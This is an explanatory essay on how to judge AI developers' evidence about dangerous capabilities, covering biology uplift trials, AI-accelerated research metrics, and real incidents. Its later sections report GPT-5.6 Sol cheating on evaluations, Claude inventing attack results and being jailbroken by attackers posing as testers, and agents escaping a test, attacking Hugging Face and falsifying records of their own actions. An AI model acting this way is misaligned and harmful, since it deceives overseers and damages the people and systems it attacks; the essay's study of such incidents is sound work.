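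So the trial neither shows nor rules out a moderate effect, because the ranges include no effect and a somewhat negative one but also extend past a doubling. It suggests that a very large effect, such as turning most novices into competent virologists, is unlikely for these models and these users. Anyone who inferred such an effect from the exam scores was probably wrong. The combined analysis deserves slightly less weight than the main one because the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had finished, though other versions of the statistical model gave similar overall estimates.

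Someone who wanted to make AI look dangerous could quote the same paper. On the task of growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a gap that narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, a gap that meets the standard. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the tasks, the completion rate was higher in the AI group. But the steps come in sequence, and people who complete the fifth have also completed the first four, so the 21 results are far from independent. The results probably mean that AI helped people get started and get further, but that something it couldn't help with then stopped many of them.

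### What written tests miss

Hong and colleagues offer two main explanations for the gap between exam scores and laboratory results. First, experts write the exam questions in technical language and supply all the relevant facts, while a novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out what to ask, and recognise a bad answer. Second, the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often gave wrong answers on a task that required them to analyse genetic sequences. On that task, the AI group asked for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones.

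Some of the skill is also manual and visual. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The other explanation is that the participants didn't use the models well. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. If so, the trial underestimates what a more practised user could do. However, people who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, which is some evidence against this explanation.

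The trial partly supports Noosphere89's view that exam scores overstate real usefulness, though the reasons Hong and colleagues suggest have more to do with the user than with the model's memory. It also makes Google's and OpenAI's spring 2025 verdicts look more reasonable than their published evidence did. It doesn't show that Anthropic's precaution with Opus 4 was a mistake, because the laboratory provided equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain. AI might help more or less with obtaining them than it did with the laboratory work.

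The result also has limited bearing on newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case, and models have improved since. A card from late 2026 that cited this trial as evidence that its model is safe would be relying on a test of models more than a year older. The participants were also novices, so the trial did not measure how much AI helps experts.

### Above one threshold and below the next

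Anthropic's two thresholds separate these groups of people. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background with known weapons. CB-2 covers models that could replace the rare specialists that even a well-funded group would need to develop a new weapon. A trial like Hong and colleagues' provides evidence about CB-1, but Anthropic has to judge CB-2 mainly from exercises with experts.

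In the September 2026 card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but places it below the CB-2 threshold, and bases both judgments on comparisons with earlier models. Anthropic already treated earlier, weaker models as having CB-1 capabilities, so it makes sense to treat a stronger one the same way. If Anthropic is wrong about this, some biologists face safeguards they didn't need. For CB-2, Anthropic argues that Opus 5.5 is below the threshold because Claude Mythos 5.1 was below it and Opus 5.5 is only modestly different. A mistake here would leave a more dangerous model under the wrong safeguards, so the CB-2 judgment needs better evidence than the CB-1 judgment.

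The comparison is more reassuring the further the earlier model was below the threshold. In its June card for Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic called its judgement on CB-2 much less clear than for previous models, and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The next month it judged that Claude Opus 5 also had CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic based this on the model being roughly as capable as Mythos. Each comparison is sensible on its own, but together they risk the ratcheting effect that McCaslin and colleagues describe. If the first model was already close to the threshold, a few small increases in capability could be enough to cross it.

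Anthropic's second argument is better because it doesn't depend on the size of each improvement. Anthropic considers certain weaknesses disqualifying, and Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of them. A model that lacks sound judgement about which ideas will work can't replace a specialist whose job requires it, however well the model does on everything else.

A reader can check this argument for two weak points. First, the weakness may come from the way people used the model rather than from the model itself. Better tools can fix some failings, but others persist despite every attempt to fix them. Second, a person on the attacking team may be able to supply what the model lacks. Whether they could depends on how Anthropic words the threshold.

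Anthropic changed that wording in the spring of 2026. CB-2 had been about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' published terms. In the new version, a model meets the threshold only if it can substitute for world-leading specialists through the whole development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but its August Risk Report lists an "updated threshold" for novel weapons among the changes to its policy.

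The change in wording matters for the argument about weaknesses. A team backed by experts already has people with judgement, and it could benefit greatly from a model that reads the literature and runs the calculations quickly. Poor judgement might therefore not have kept a model below CB-2 under the old wording, though it clearly does under the new one. Anthropic had described the revision by 28 May, in the card for Claude Opus 4.8. Twelve days later, it published its statement that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which sounds close to the old description of CB-2. This isn't evidence of bad faith, and the new version helps readers by being more specific. But "below CB-2" means something different in cards published after the change than in earlier ones.

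### Estimating how much time the model saved

The November card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the next model in the series, illustrates how hard the CB-2 judgement is. thezvi quotes from an exercise in which participants used the model on one of two research scenarios, involving either viruses that infect bacteria or rare-earth elements. In the first scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within the 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the second. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with an estimate of 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

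These figures suggest a large effect. Fifteen working days is about 120 hours, more than seven times the 16 hours allowed. The estimate for Mythos 5.2 is also nearly 80% higher than the one for Opus 5.5, although thezvi, like Anthropic, considers the overall improvement modest. But the 15 days are the graders' guess at how long the work would have taken, and the participants were also guessing when they said what they could have done alone. A comparison group without the model would have replaced both guesses with a measurement, as it did in the laboratory trial, where people's beliefs about how much AI helped were a poor guide.

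The quality of the work suggests a less capable model than its speed does. No report in the exercise, from any model so far, has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic writes that the model overestimates how new its ideas are and cites research that is only superficially relevant. If the model does three weeks of work in two days but the resulting plan probably wouldn't work, it has saved the team time but hasn't replaced its best scientist.

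That supports Anthropic's verdict, but thezvi asks what number would have reversed it. That number could be a feasibility score of 5, an estimate of 30 days, or neither. Without a figure set in advance, readers cannot tell how close the series has come to the threshold.

The expert evidence is also thin. Only three experts gave feedback on how much help Mythos 5.1, the comparison model for Opus 5.5, offered with chemical weapons. Even if all three thought it offered little, most such experts could disagree. If 63% did, three experts chosen at random would still all say it offered little about 5% of the time. Consulting more experts would help more than publishing longer quotations from the same few.

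OpenAI's 2025 High threshold, for helping novices to create known threats, is close to CB-1. For GPT-6 Astra's test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, OpenAI gives readers a figure of 80% to compare with the score, which Anthropic doesn't do for CB-2. Astra scored either well below 80% or above it, depending on how OpenAI counted refusals. With a published figure, outsiders can at least see that the result is unclear and why, although an exam score alone can't show whether a novice would succeed in a laboratory.

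### When the verdict depends on the safeguards

Readers who want to know what safeguards a model has must look beyond its capability category, because Anthropic can protect models in the same category differently. It treats Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities. Anthropic says Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 have the same protections against biological and chemical misuse. Opus 5.5 has the expanded biology safeguards that Anthropic uses for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

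thezvi noticed that Opus 5 did marginally better than Mythos 5 on virology and asked why Fable, which is Mythos with more safeguards, needed stricter biology filters than Opus 5 did. Anthropic's answer was that Opus 5 had weaknesses of its own, such as wasting effort on checking its work and misjudging how much a task required. The question became more pointed in November. When Fable 5.2 blocks a biology request, the user gets an answer from Opus 5 instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This is a reasonable design if Opus 5 is really less useful for weapons work, or if its own filters catch the requests that matter. The virology scores alone don't show either.

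Anthropic also says that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that its safeguards are just as robust. Both could be true, since most of the blocked requests may have come from ordinary researchers, but the number of blocked requests doesn't show whether the safeguards are as robust. Suppose the old filter blocked 1,000 requests, ten of them from people with bad intentions, and the new one blocks 600. The 600 might include all ten or none. To judge the claim, readers need to know what share of dangerous requests each version stops when both are tested on the same requests and against people trying to get around the safeguards.

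## Judging claims about AI doing AI research

A developer can use its own staff's daily work, rather than a substitute test, to judge whether AI speeds up AI research. Outsiders see very little of that work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that direct evidence has to come from within AI companies. This evidence consists mainly of the developer's own productivity records, its staff's opinions and tests on private tasks.

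These claims matter because faster AI development could bring dangerous abilities before the safeguards against them are ready. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to have reached that point.

Even insiders have no comparison group, because there is no second Anthropic working without Claude. The easiest alternative is to ask employees how much AI speeds them up, but their answers can be far off. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's models were improving only about 1.9 times as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la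 IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up one employee doesn't speed up the whole company equally. Someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

### Relying on a staff survey

Anthropic relied on a survey in its late 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 because most of its tests of independent research work were saturated. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, criticised the card soon afterwards. He agreed with Anthropic that the model was very likely below the company's threshold for AI research, but said he would have been much less sure based on the card alone.

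Greenblatt's confidence came from other evidence. METR had measured how long a task the model could complete, and he assumed Opus 4.5 was a fairly small step up from earlier models. He also made assumptions about the tests and the survey that he admitted were hard to explain. A reader without that background would have had little reason to share his confidence.

Greenblatt objected mainly to the survey's pass mark. Anthropic would treat the model as below the threshold if most of the staff surveyed thought it couldn't automate a junior researcher's job and most thought it made them less than three times as productive. If Larch asked 16 researchers the first question, it would count the result as reassuring even if seven said the model could do the job. Greenblatt thought that if even a quarter of the staff said so, that would be strong evidence of a substantial chance that the model could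 do it. He wanted Anthropic to publish the exact questions, survey only people who had used the model for more than a week or two, and add tasks that take a person a week or two.

One reply disputed Greenblatt's assumption about continuity. The commenter thought Opus 4.5 might have had much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) than Opus 4 or 4.1, and took its lower price as a sign that Anthropic had better hardware to run it on. If so, the older models would be a poorer guide to Opus 4.5. Greenblatt's other evidence would still count. He also thought Anthropic was probably testing capabilities better than most of its competitors.

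The same weakness appeared in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company based its judgement of Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, citing the small sample, the survey's framing and earlier research showing that people answer such questions badly. In July, thezvi was still complaining that Anthropic's tests of independent work were saturated and that the company was "going on vibes".

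### A sustained doubling

In its more recent cards, Anthropic considers whether a model could replace its research staff and whether AI has dramatically accelerated the company's progress. The second test is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace of development. One unusually good month wouldn't count, nor would a doubling that came from buying more computers.

Anthropic argues in the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model hasn't met this standard. It describes the model as "far from substituting" for its scientists and engineers, and says its internal measures don't show a sustained doubling due to AI. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic could point out that the model did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. It can't make that argument for Opus 5.5, which it rates at or slightly above Mythos 5.1 in AI research, so the internal measures matter more.

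The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. If a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on such an index and now gain 19, progress is 1.9 times as fast. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the Opus 5.5 card put the speedup at 1.5 or more. A speedup of 1.5 means 18 months of progress in a year, but a reader who knew only that Anthropic was below its threshold might assume little had changed.

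Anthropic also writes that external testing was "consistent with this determination". In its summary of that testing, METR (2026) says it had 10 business days of access and used five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR looked for dramatic acceleration but says it didn't aim to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Its findings can therefore be consistent with Anthropic's determination without confirming it.

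Six weeks later, METR published a much deeper study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae explains that this is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer, unreleased models. thezvi points out that someone looking only at the public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

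*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. The index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster.

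Even a speedup of exactly 2 wouldn't settle the question, because Anthropic counts only the part due to AI. METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. If that share applies to the increase over the old pace, the speedup due to AI is

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7,

which is below Anthropic's standard. But AI would account for a full doubling if the total speedup were 2.25, which is well within METR's range. On these figures, an outsider can't say whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

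People at METR have leaned towards thinking that Anthropic has crossed its early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but calls it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the threshold. thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, commenting on her colleagues' work, as saying that Anthropic seems to have crossed it. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so well-informed outsiders can be wrong about this too.

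Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report on where Anthropic stands in relation to its own policy.

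### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The figure comes from a prototype index based on an Epoch AI scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI working with no human involved). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means AL4, where AI can do most of a task that a person describes in general terms and supervises. At AL3, AI collaborates and may do large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

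A person still supervises the work that Claude "leads". A person may also have chosen the problem and written the prompt, though readers could easily take "leads" to mean that Claude decides what to research.

Anthropic used its own models to make the measurement from Slack messages and other internal records. It acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Small rating errors could matter a lot because so much of the work is one level below "leads". Suppose Claude led 10% of the work and collaborated on 80%. If the rater mistook one in five collaborations for "leads", the index would be 26%.

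The February figure makes a constant bias of that size less likely. A rater that inflated one collaboration in five would have produced a figure far above 1% in February, unless Claude collaborated on very little work then. This holds only if Anthropic used the same rules and rating model for both months, and if staff described Claude's work in their messages the same way in both.

The index could also rise because the work has changed. Suppose Larch's staff complete 100 tasks in February and the same 100 in August, when AI agents also do 35 small jobs that nobody would previously have bothered with. AI now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, though the staff's work has not changed. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog raised this objection to any measure of the share of work done by AI, because having AI changes what work a company does.

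The 26% figure also doesn't measure how much faster the company works. If Claude did that 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the company would finish about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, if Claude can't speed up the slowest steps.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI made a different claim the same month, that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate or a limit on how much help the system may need, so it is fairly easy to meet.

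OpenAI reports that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This fits a definition that includes human direction, but those tasks represent a day's work at most, so they provide little evidence about tasks of "a few days".

An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 100 tasks included 40 clear successes, 20 clear failures and 40 uncertain cases, the published success rate would be 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. OpenAI found that success rates generally rose from January to July, but readers would need to know how many tasks were excluded to judge how large the rise was.

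The post's most quotable figure is that OpenAI's research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This measures running time rather than results, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds as much as one that spends eight hours solving the problem. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly interprets the figure as how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

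OpenAI acknowledges several of these limits. It says that its researchers each run more experiments now but also have much more computing power, and it expects overall progress to be slower than the growth in these measures. Other evidence is harder to dismiss, such as the drop in requests for technical help in a main internal channel. OpenAI hasn't found that those requests moved to another channel staffed by people. The post is better evidence that agents have become a large part of research at OpenAI than it is of any particular speedup.

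### One model with three time horizons

Outside testing avoids having developers rate themselves, but the testers also have to decide what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that the time horizon isn't how long the model can keep running.

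Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, Sol extracted hidden code containing the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range | What a reader given only this figure might believe |
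|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Sol can handle nearly two weeks of work |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated | Sol can handle nearly seven weeks of work |

The figures are so far apart because the horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves three without cheating, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the tester drops those five tasks, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Tasks of that length are beyond the model's horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

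None of the rules is clearly right. The first, METR's standard method, may underestimate a model that cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving those runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* adds that METR's tasks take people at most about a day, so the two higher figures are extrapolations well beyond the test.

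METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It instead used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research and didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Greenblatt had reasoned similarly about Opus 4.5. This approach works well while models improve steadily, but it is least reliable for a model that jumps ahead of the trend, which is the kind people most need to identify.

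### Disclosures that would help

Developers could make these claims much easier to judge without explaining how they train their models. Anthropic could publish a few redacted tasks that Claude rated "leads" and a few that it rated "collaborates", so that readers could see how the two differ. OpenAI could do the same for tasks that its classifier marked as successes, failures or uncertain. Some tasks would reveal too much about current research, but older or routine ones should be safer to publish.

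The rating rules matter as much as the samples. Readers need to know whether the 26% is a share of tasks, hours or something else, and how the rater handles incomplete records. For the doubling yardstick, Anthropic could state in advance which models and benchmarks it will include, how long an acceleration must last to count as sustained, and how it will separate AI's contribution from other causes. METR's estimates, which range from 1.1 to 2.9, show how much room a company would otherwise have to choose a method after seeing the results.

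People could also re-rate a random subset of the work without seeing Claude's ratings. If the tasks are a fair sample and the human ratings are reliable, 400 tasks would be enough to estimate the share of work Claude leads, give or take about 4 percentage points. Ideally, some raters would come from outside the company, since employees may share its assumptions about what counts as leading.

Finally, developers could repeat the same measurement over time. Anthropic plans to publish its index regularly, and OpenAI says companies should have to track their progress publicly. But if Anthropic switches to a newer Claude as the rater, the index could change even if the work hasn't. Anthropic could check for this by having the new model re-rate the February and August records and publishing both sets of results.

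## Judging reports of real attacks and incidents

Some evidence of dangerous capabilities comes from real attacks, either by people misusing a released model or by a developer's own models during testing. This evidence doesn't depend on how closely a practice system resembles a real company's network. A single confirmed break-in can be enough to show that a model has the relevant capability.

A real attack doesn't come with a fixed set of tasks or a comparison group, and there is usually no record of attackers who tried the same thing and gave up. The developer often holds most of the logs and chooses which cases to publish. Readers therefore need to ask who the victims were, what investigators recovered from their systems, and whether anyone other than the developer could confirm the account.

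### About thirty targets and a handful of break-ins

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. In September 2025, Anthropic found the group using the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and believes this was the first documented cyberattack carried out at scale largely without human intervention.

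The 30 organisations were targets, and most of them may never have been breached. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions and didn't name the victims. *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, an otherwise careful article in the specialist outlet CyberScoop, confuses the two numbers in its opening sentence, which says Anthropic claimed that the group breached at least 30 organisations.

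In *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Ars Technica asks what use the automation was if so few attacks succeeded, and whether more traditional methods would have worked better. Nobody can answer that, because no human team attacked the same 30 targets. If the "handful" of successful attacks means four, the success rate was 13%, which isn't obviously poor against large organisations.

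Anthropic also reports that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It claimed to have obtained passwords, but they didn't work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The admission is believable because it makes the attack look less impressive, but Anthropic doesn't say how often this happened. If Claude's record of an attack includes invented successes, a log entry recording a break-in isn't good evidence that one happened. Anthropic says it validated the handful of intrusions and notified the affected organisations, but it doesn't explain how it validated them.

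### What the 80% to 90% measures

Anthropic bases its estimate on the operation's speed, number of requests and pattern of activity. At its peak, the group's system made several requests a second, too many for a person to have typed each one, so the work was automated. But readers can't tell from the speed how many of the decisions Claude made. A simple program that calls the model repeatedly would produce the same pattern, and ordinary scanning tools also work faster than people.

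The percentage depends on what one counts. Anthropic gives times for both sides in two examples. Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes in the first, and Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes in the second. Claude's share of the time was between 86% and 99% in both, and its share of the requests would probably be higher. Its share of the important decisions could be much lower, since people chose the targets and approved each move from scouting to attack. Anthropic doesn't say which measure it used. It also gives Claude's share as a percentage of "tactical work" but the human share as 10% to 20% of "total effort", which is a broader category.

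Claude's share of the work in an attack depends on whether the count includes the time people spent building the attack system, and on how many targets they used it against. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that building the system was the hardest part and was "human intensive". Suppose Claude spent 40 hours on each target and the operators spent five. Without counting the time spent building the system, Claude's share would be 89%. If people also spent 200 hours building it, Claude's share would be 16% with one target and 77% with 30.

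Anthropic could also see only what passed through Claude. It writes that the operators had to validate all of Claude's claimed results carefully. They may have done some of that work outside Claude, so the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low for the operation as a whole.

Klein gave a more useful figure in the same interview, estimating that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. This is an estimate of uplift, but like the graders' estimates in Anthropic's biology exercise, it has no comparison group. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, pointed out that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated and which the attackers could have done with standard tools.

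### Traces that defenders can look for

Security companies usually publish indicators of compromise with a report like this. These are traces an attacker leaves, such as internet addresses, domain names and fingerprints of malicious files (short codes computed from their contents). Other companies can search their own systems for these traces to find out whether the same attacker has been there.

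Anthropic published no indicators. According to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), the security researcher Kevin Beaumont took this as a strong sign that the company didn't want people to check its claims. The Stack quotes another specialist who found almost nothing in the report that anyone could verify, and notes that Anthropic didn't name any of the open-source tools the group used. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research laboratories and others that have information-sharing agreements with it, but didn't want to make them public.

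Sharing indicators privately avoids telling the attackers which traces to change and may protect many likely targets, but it doesn't help companies outside the sharing agreements or readers trying to judge the claim. Easterly credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks, but wanted prompts, code samples and an account of the failures so that defenders could learn from them. The disclosure did give defenders some useful information, including that the attackers had got past Claude's safeguards by posing as security testers and splitting the attack into harmless-looking tasks.

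Publishing indicators would have settled less than some critics implied. A company that found one of the addresses in its logs would have had evidence that the attackers existed and had reached its network, but would have learned very little about whether a person or Claude had chosen each step. Anthropic's records contain better evidence of that, and Anthropic could have published some of it, such as a redacted transcript of one attack with every human message marked.

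A company that sees only the victim's side of an attack has the opposite problem. In October 2025, the security company Volexity published a report on a different group, with indicators that readers could use to look for the attackers. Volexity was highly confident that the group used language models. It had to infer this from clues such as nonsensical decisions and the pace of the campaign, according to The Stack. Anthropic had direct evidence of AI use in the attack it reported, but gave its readers no way to look for the attackers.

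Some other objections are weaker. Beaumont complained that the techniques were all off the shelf, but Anthropic largely agrees and argues that the gain came from coordinating ordinary tools. Dan Tentler, who runs a security firm, asked why Claude would do for these attackers what it refuses to do for everyone else. The attackers posed as testers, which at least partly answers his question. Researchers at New York University had also built a similar system that automated large parts of a ransomware attack, according to CyberScoop.

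Within days of the report, Klein corrected its emphasis in an interview. He said the operation was "not fully automatic", and that Claude had to wait for a person to review its list of a target's systems before it began testing them. Confirming the rest would require a victim or one of the organisations that received the indicators to describe what it found. The attack on Hugging Face eight months later makes it more plausible that AI agents can carry out most of a real intrusion, but it involved different models and can't confirm what Claude did in 2025.

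### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had reached some of its internal data and credentials (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company had recorded more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and concluded that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, though it didn't know which model was involved. OpenAI said nothing publicly about the attack until five days later, when it disclosed that its own models had carried it out during a test of their hacking ability (OpenAI, 2026).

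Hugging Face published a detailed technical timeline in late July. Elastic, a security company, used it to work out how other defenders could detect a similar attack. Willison (2026) found another outside check in the release notes for a program that the agents had exploited. The program's maker listed eight flaws there and credited OpenAI with reporting them. The notes confirm that the flaws existed, but not what the agents did with them.

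A week after the attack on Hugging Face became public, OpenAI still hadn't said what task it had given the models or how they had got out of the test environment, according to Fortune (2026). It published a technical report on 26 August. An AI developer describing its own accident has reason to play it down, so the embarrassing details deserve particular attention. OpenAI disclosed that a monitoring tool had warned it about related activity on 27 June, and that the staff on call had advised that it wasn't necessary to stop the test. After an outage in early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal service. It shut the service down and restarted the tests two days later. It didn't discover the attack until about a week after it happened.

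Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report leaves out the exact prompt the company gave the agents. She also found it noticeably less technical than Hugging Face's report, which includes code and evidence from the affected systems.

### What METR and Redwood were given

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out the same day. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and the contents of an improvised message board the agents had used to communicate. The three also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

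The investigators had planned a single two-day visit, which would have given them a much poorer picture. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that its staff had selected. To find out how much was missing, the investigators randomly sampled messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then provided about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search, including some the investigators already had.

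When METR repeated the check on 100 random messages, it could link 99 to an agent in the new set, so the true share is very likely above 95%. Because some transcripts had gaps, METR estimates that it covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Other outside investigators could use the same method whenever a developer chooses which records they see, as long as they have a second set of records for comparison.

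### What they found and what they couldn't check

METR found that about 1,200 agents used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were the commercially available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking requests. The attack is therefore strong evidence of what large groups of these agents can do without safeguards, but weak evidence of what a customer could get GPT-5.6 Sol to do. The reverse is true of GTG-1002, whose attackers used a commercially available product and had to trick it into helping.

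The transcripts also changed the explanation for the attack, because only the agents' written reasoning showed why they did it. Hugging Face could see only their actions. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a summary in which the company said it believed the agents were trying to cheat on the test and had inferred that the site might host reference solutions. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained in the wrong way, a check OpenAI wasn't running.

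That evidence has weaknesses too. In at least 96 transcripts, agents falsified the record of some of their own actions. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it can't rule out subtler ones. The investigators learned of the successful falsification only on their third visit. They couldn't read everything, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR says Sol made mistakes and sometimes described the agents' behaviour too charitably, and METR can't rule out that Sol lied.

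The investigators couldn't run the research model, so they couldn't measure how often such an attack would succeed. When METR quotes agents discussing their remaining computing budgets, it replaces the amounts, which OpenAI redacted, with words such as "large". Readers therefore can't estimate the attack's cost, which would help them judge who else could afford one.

OpenAI also set the dates. The official period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the data came from its last week. The scope excluded the agents' earlier use of message boards, their later break-in to more of OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims. The outside investigation therefore doesn't confirm OpenAI's account of its warnings and repairs, although readers could easily assume that it does.

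OpenAI could redact non-public information and suggested changes to emphasis and tone. METR says that, apart from redactions it points out, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. It stands by its findings but admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls in drafting.

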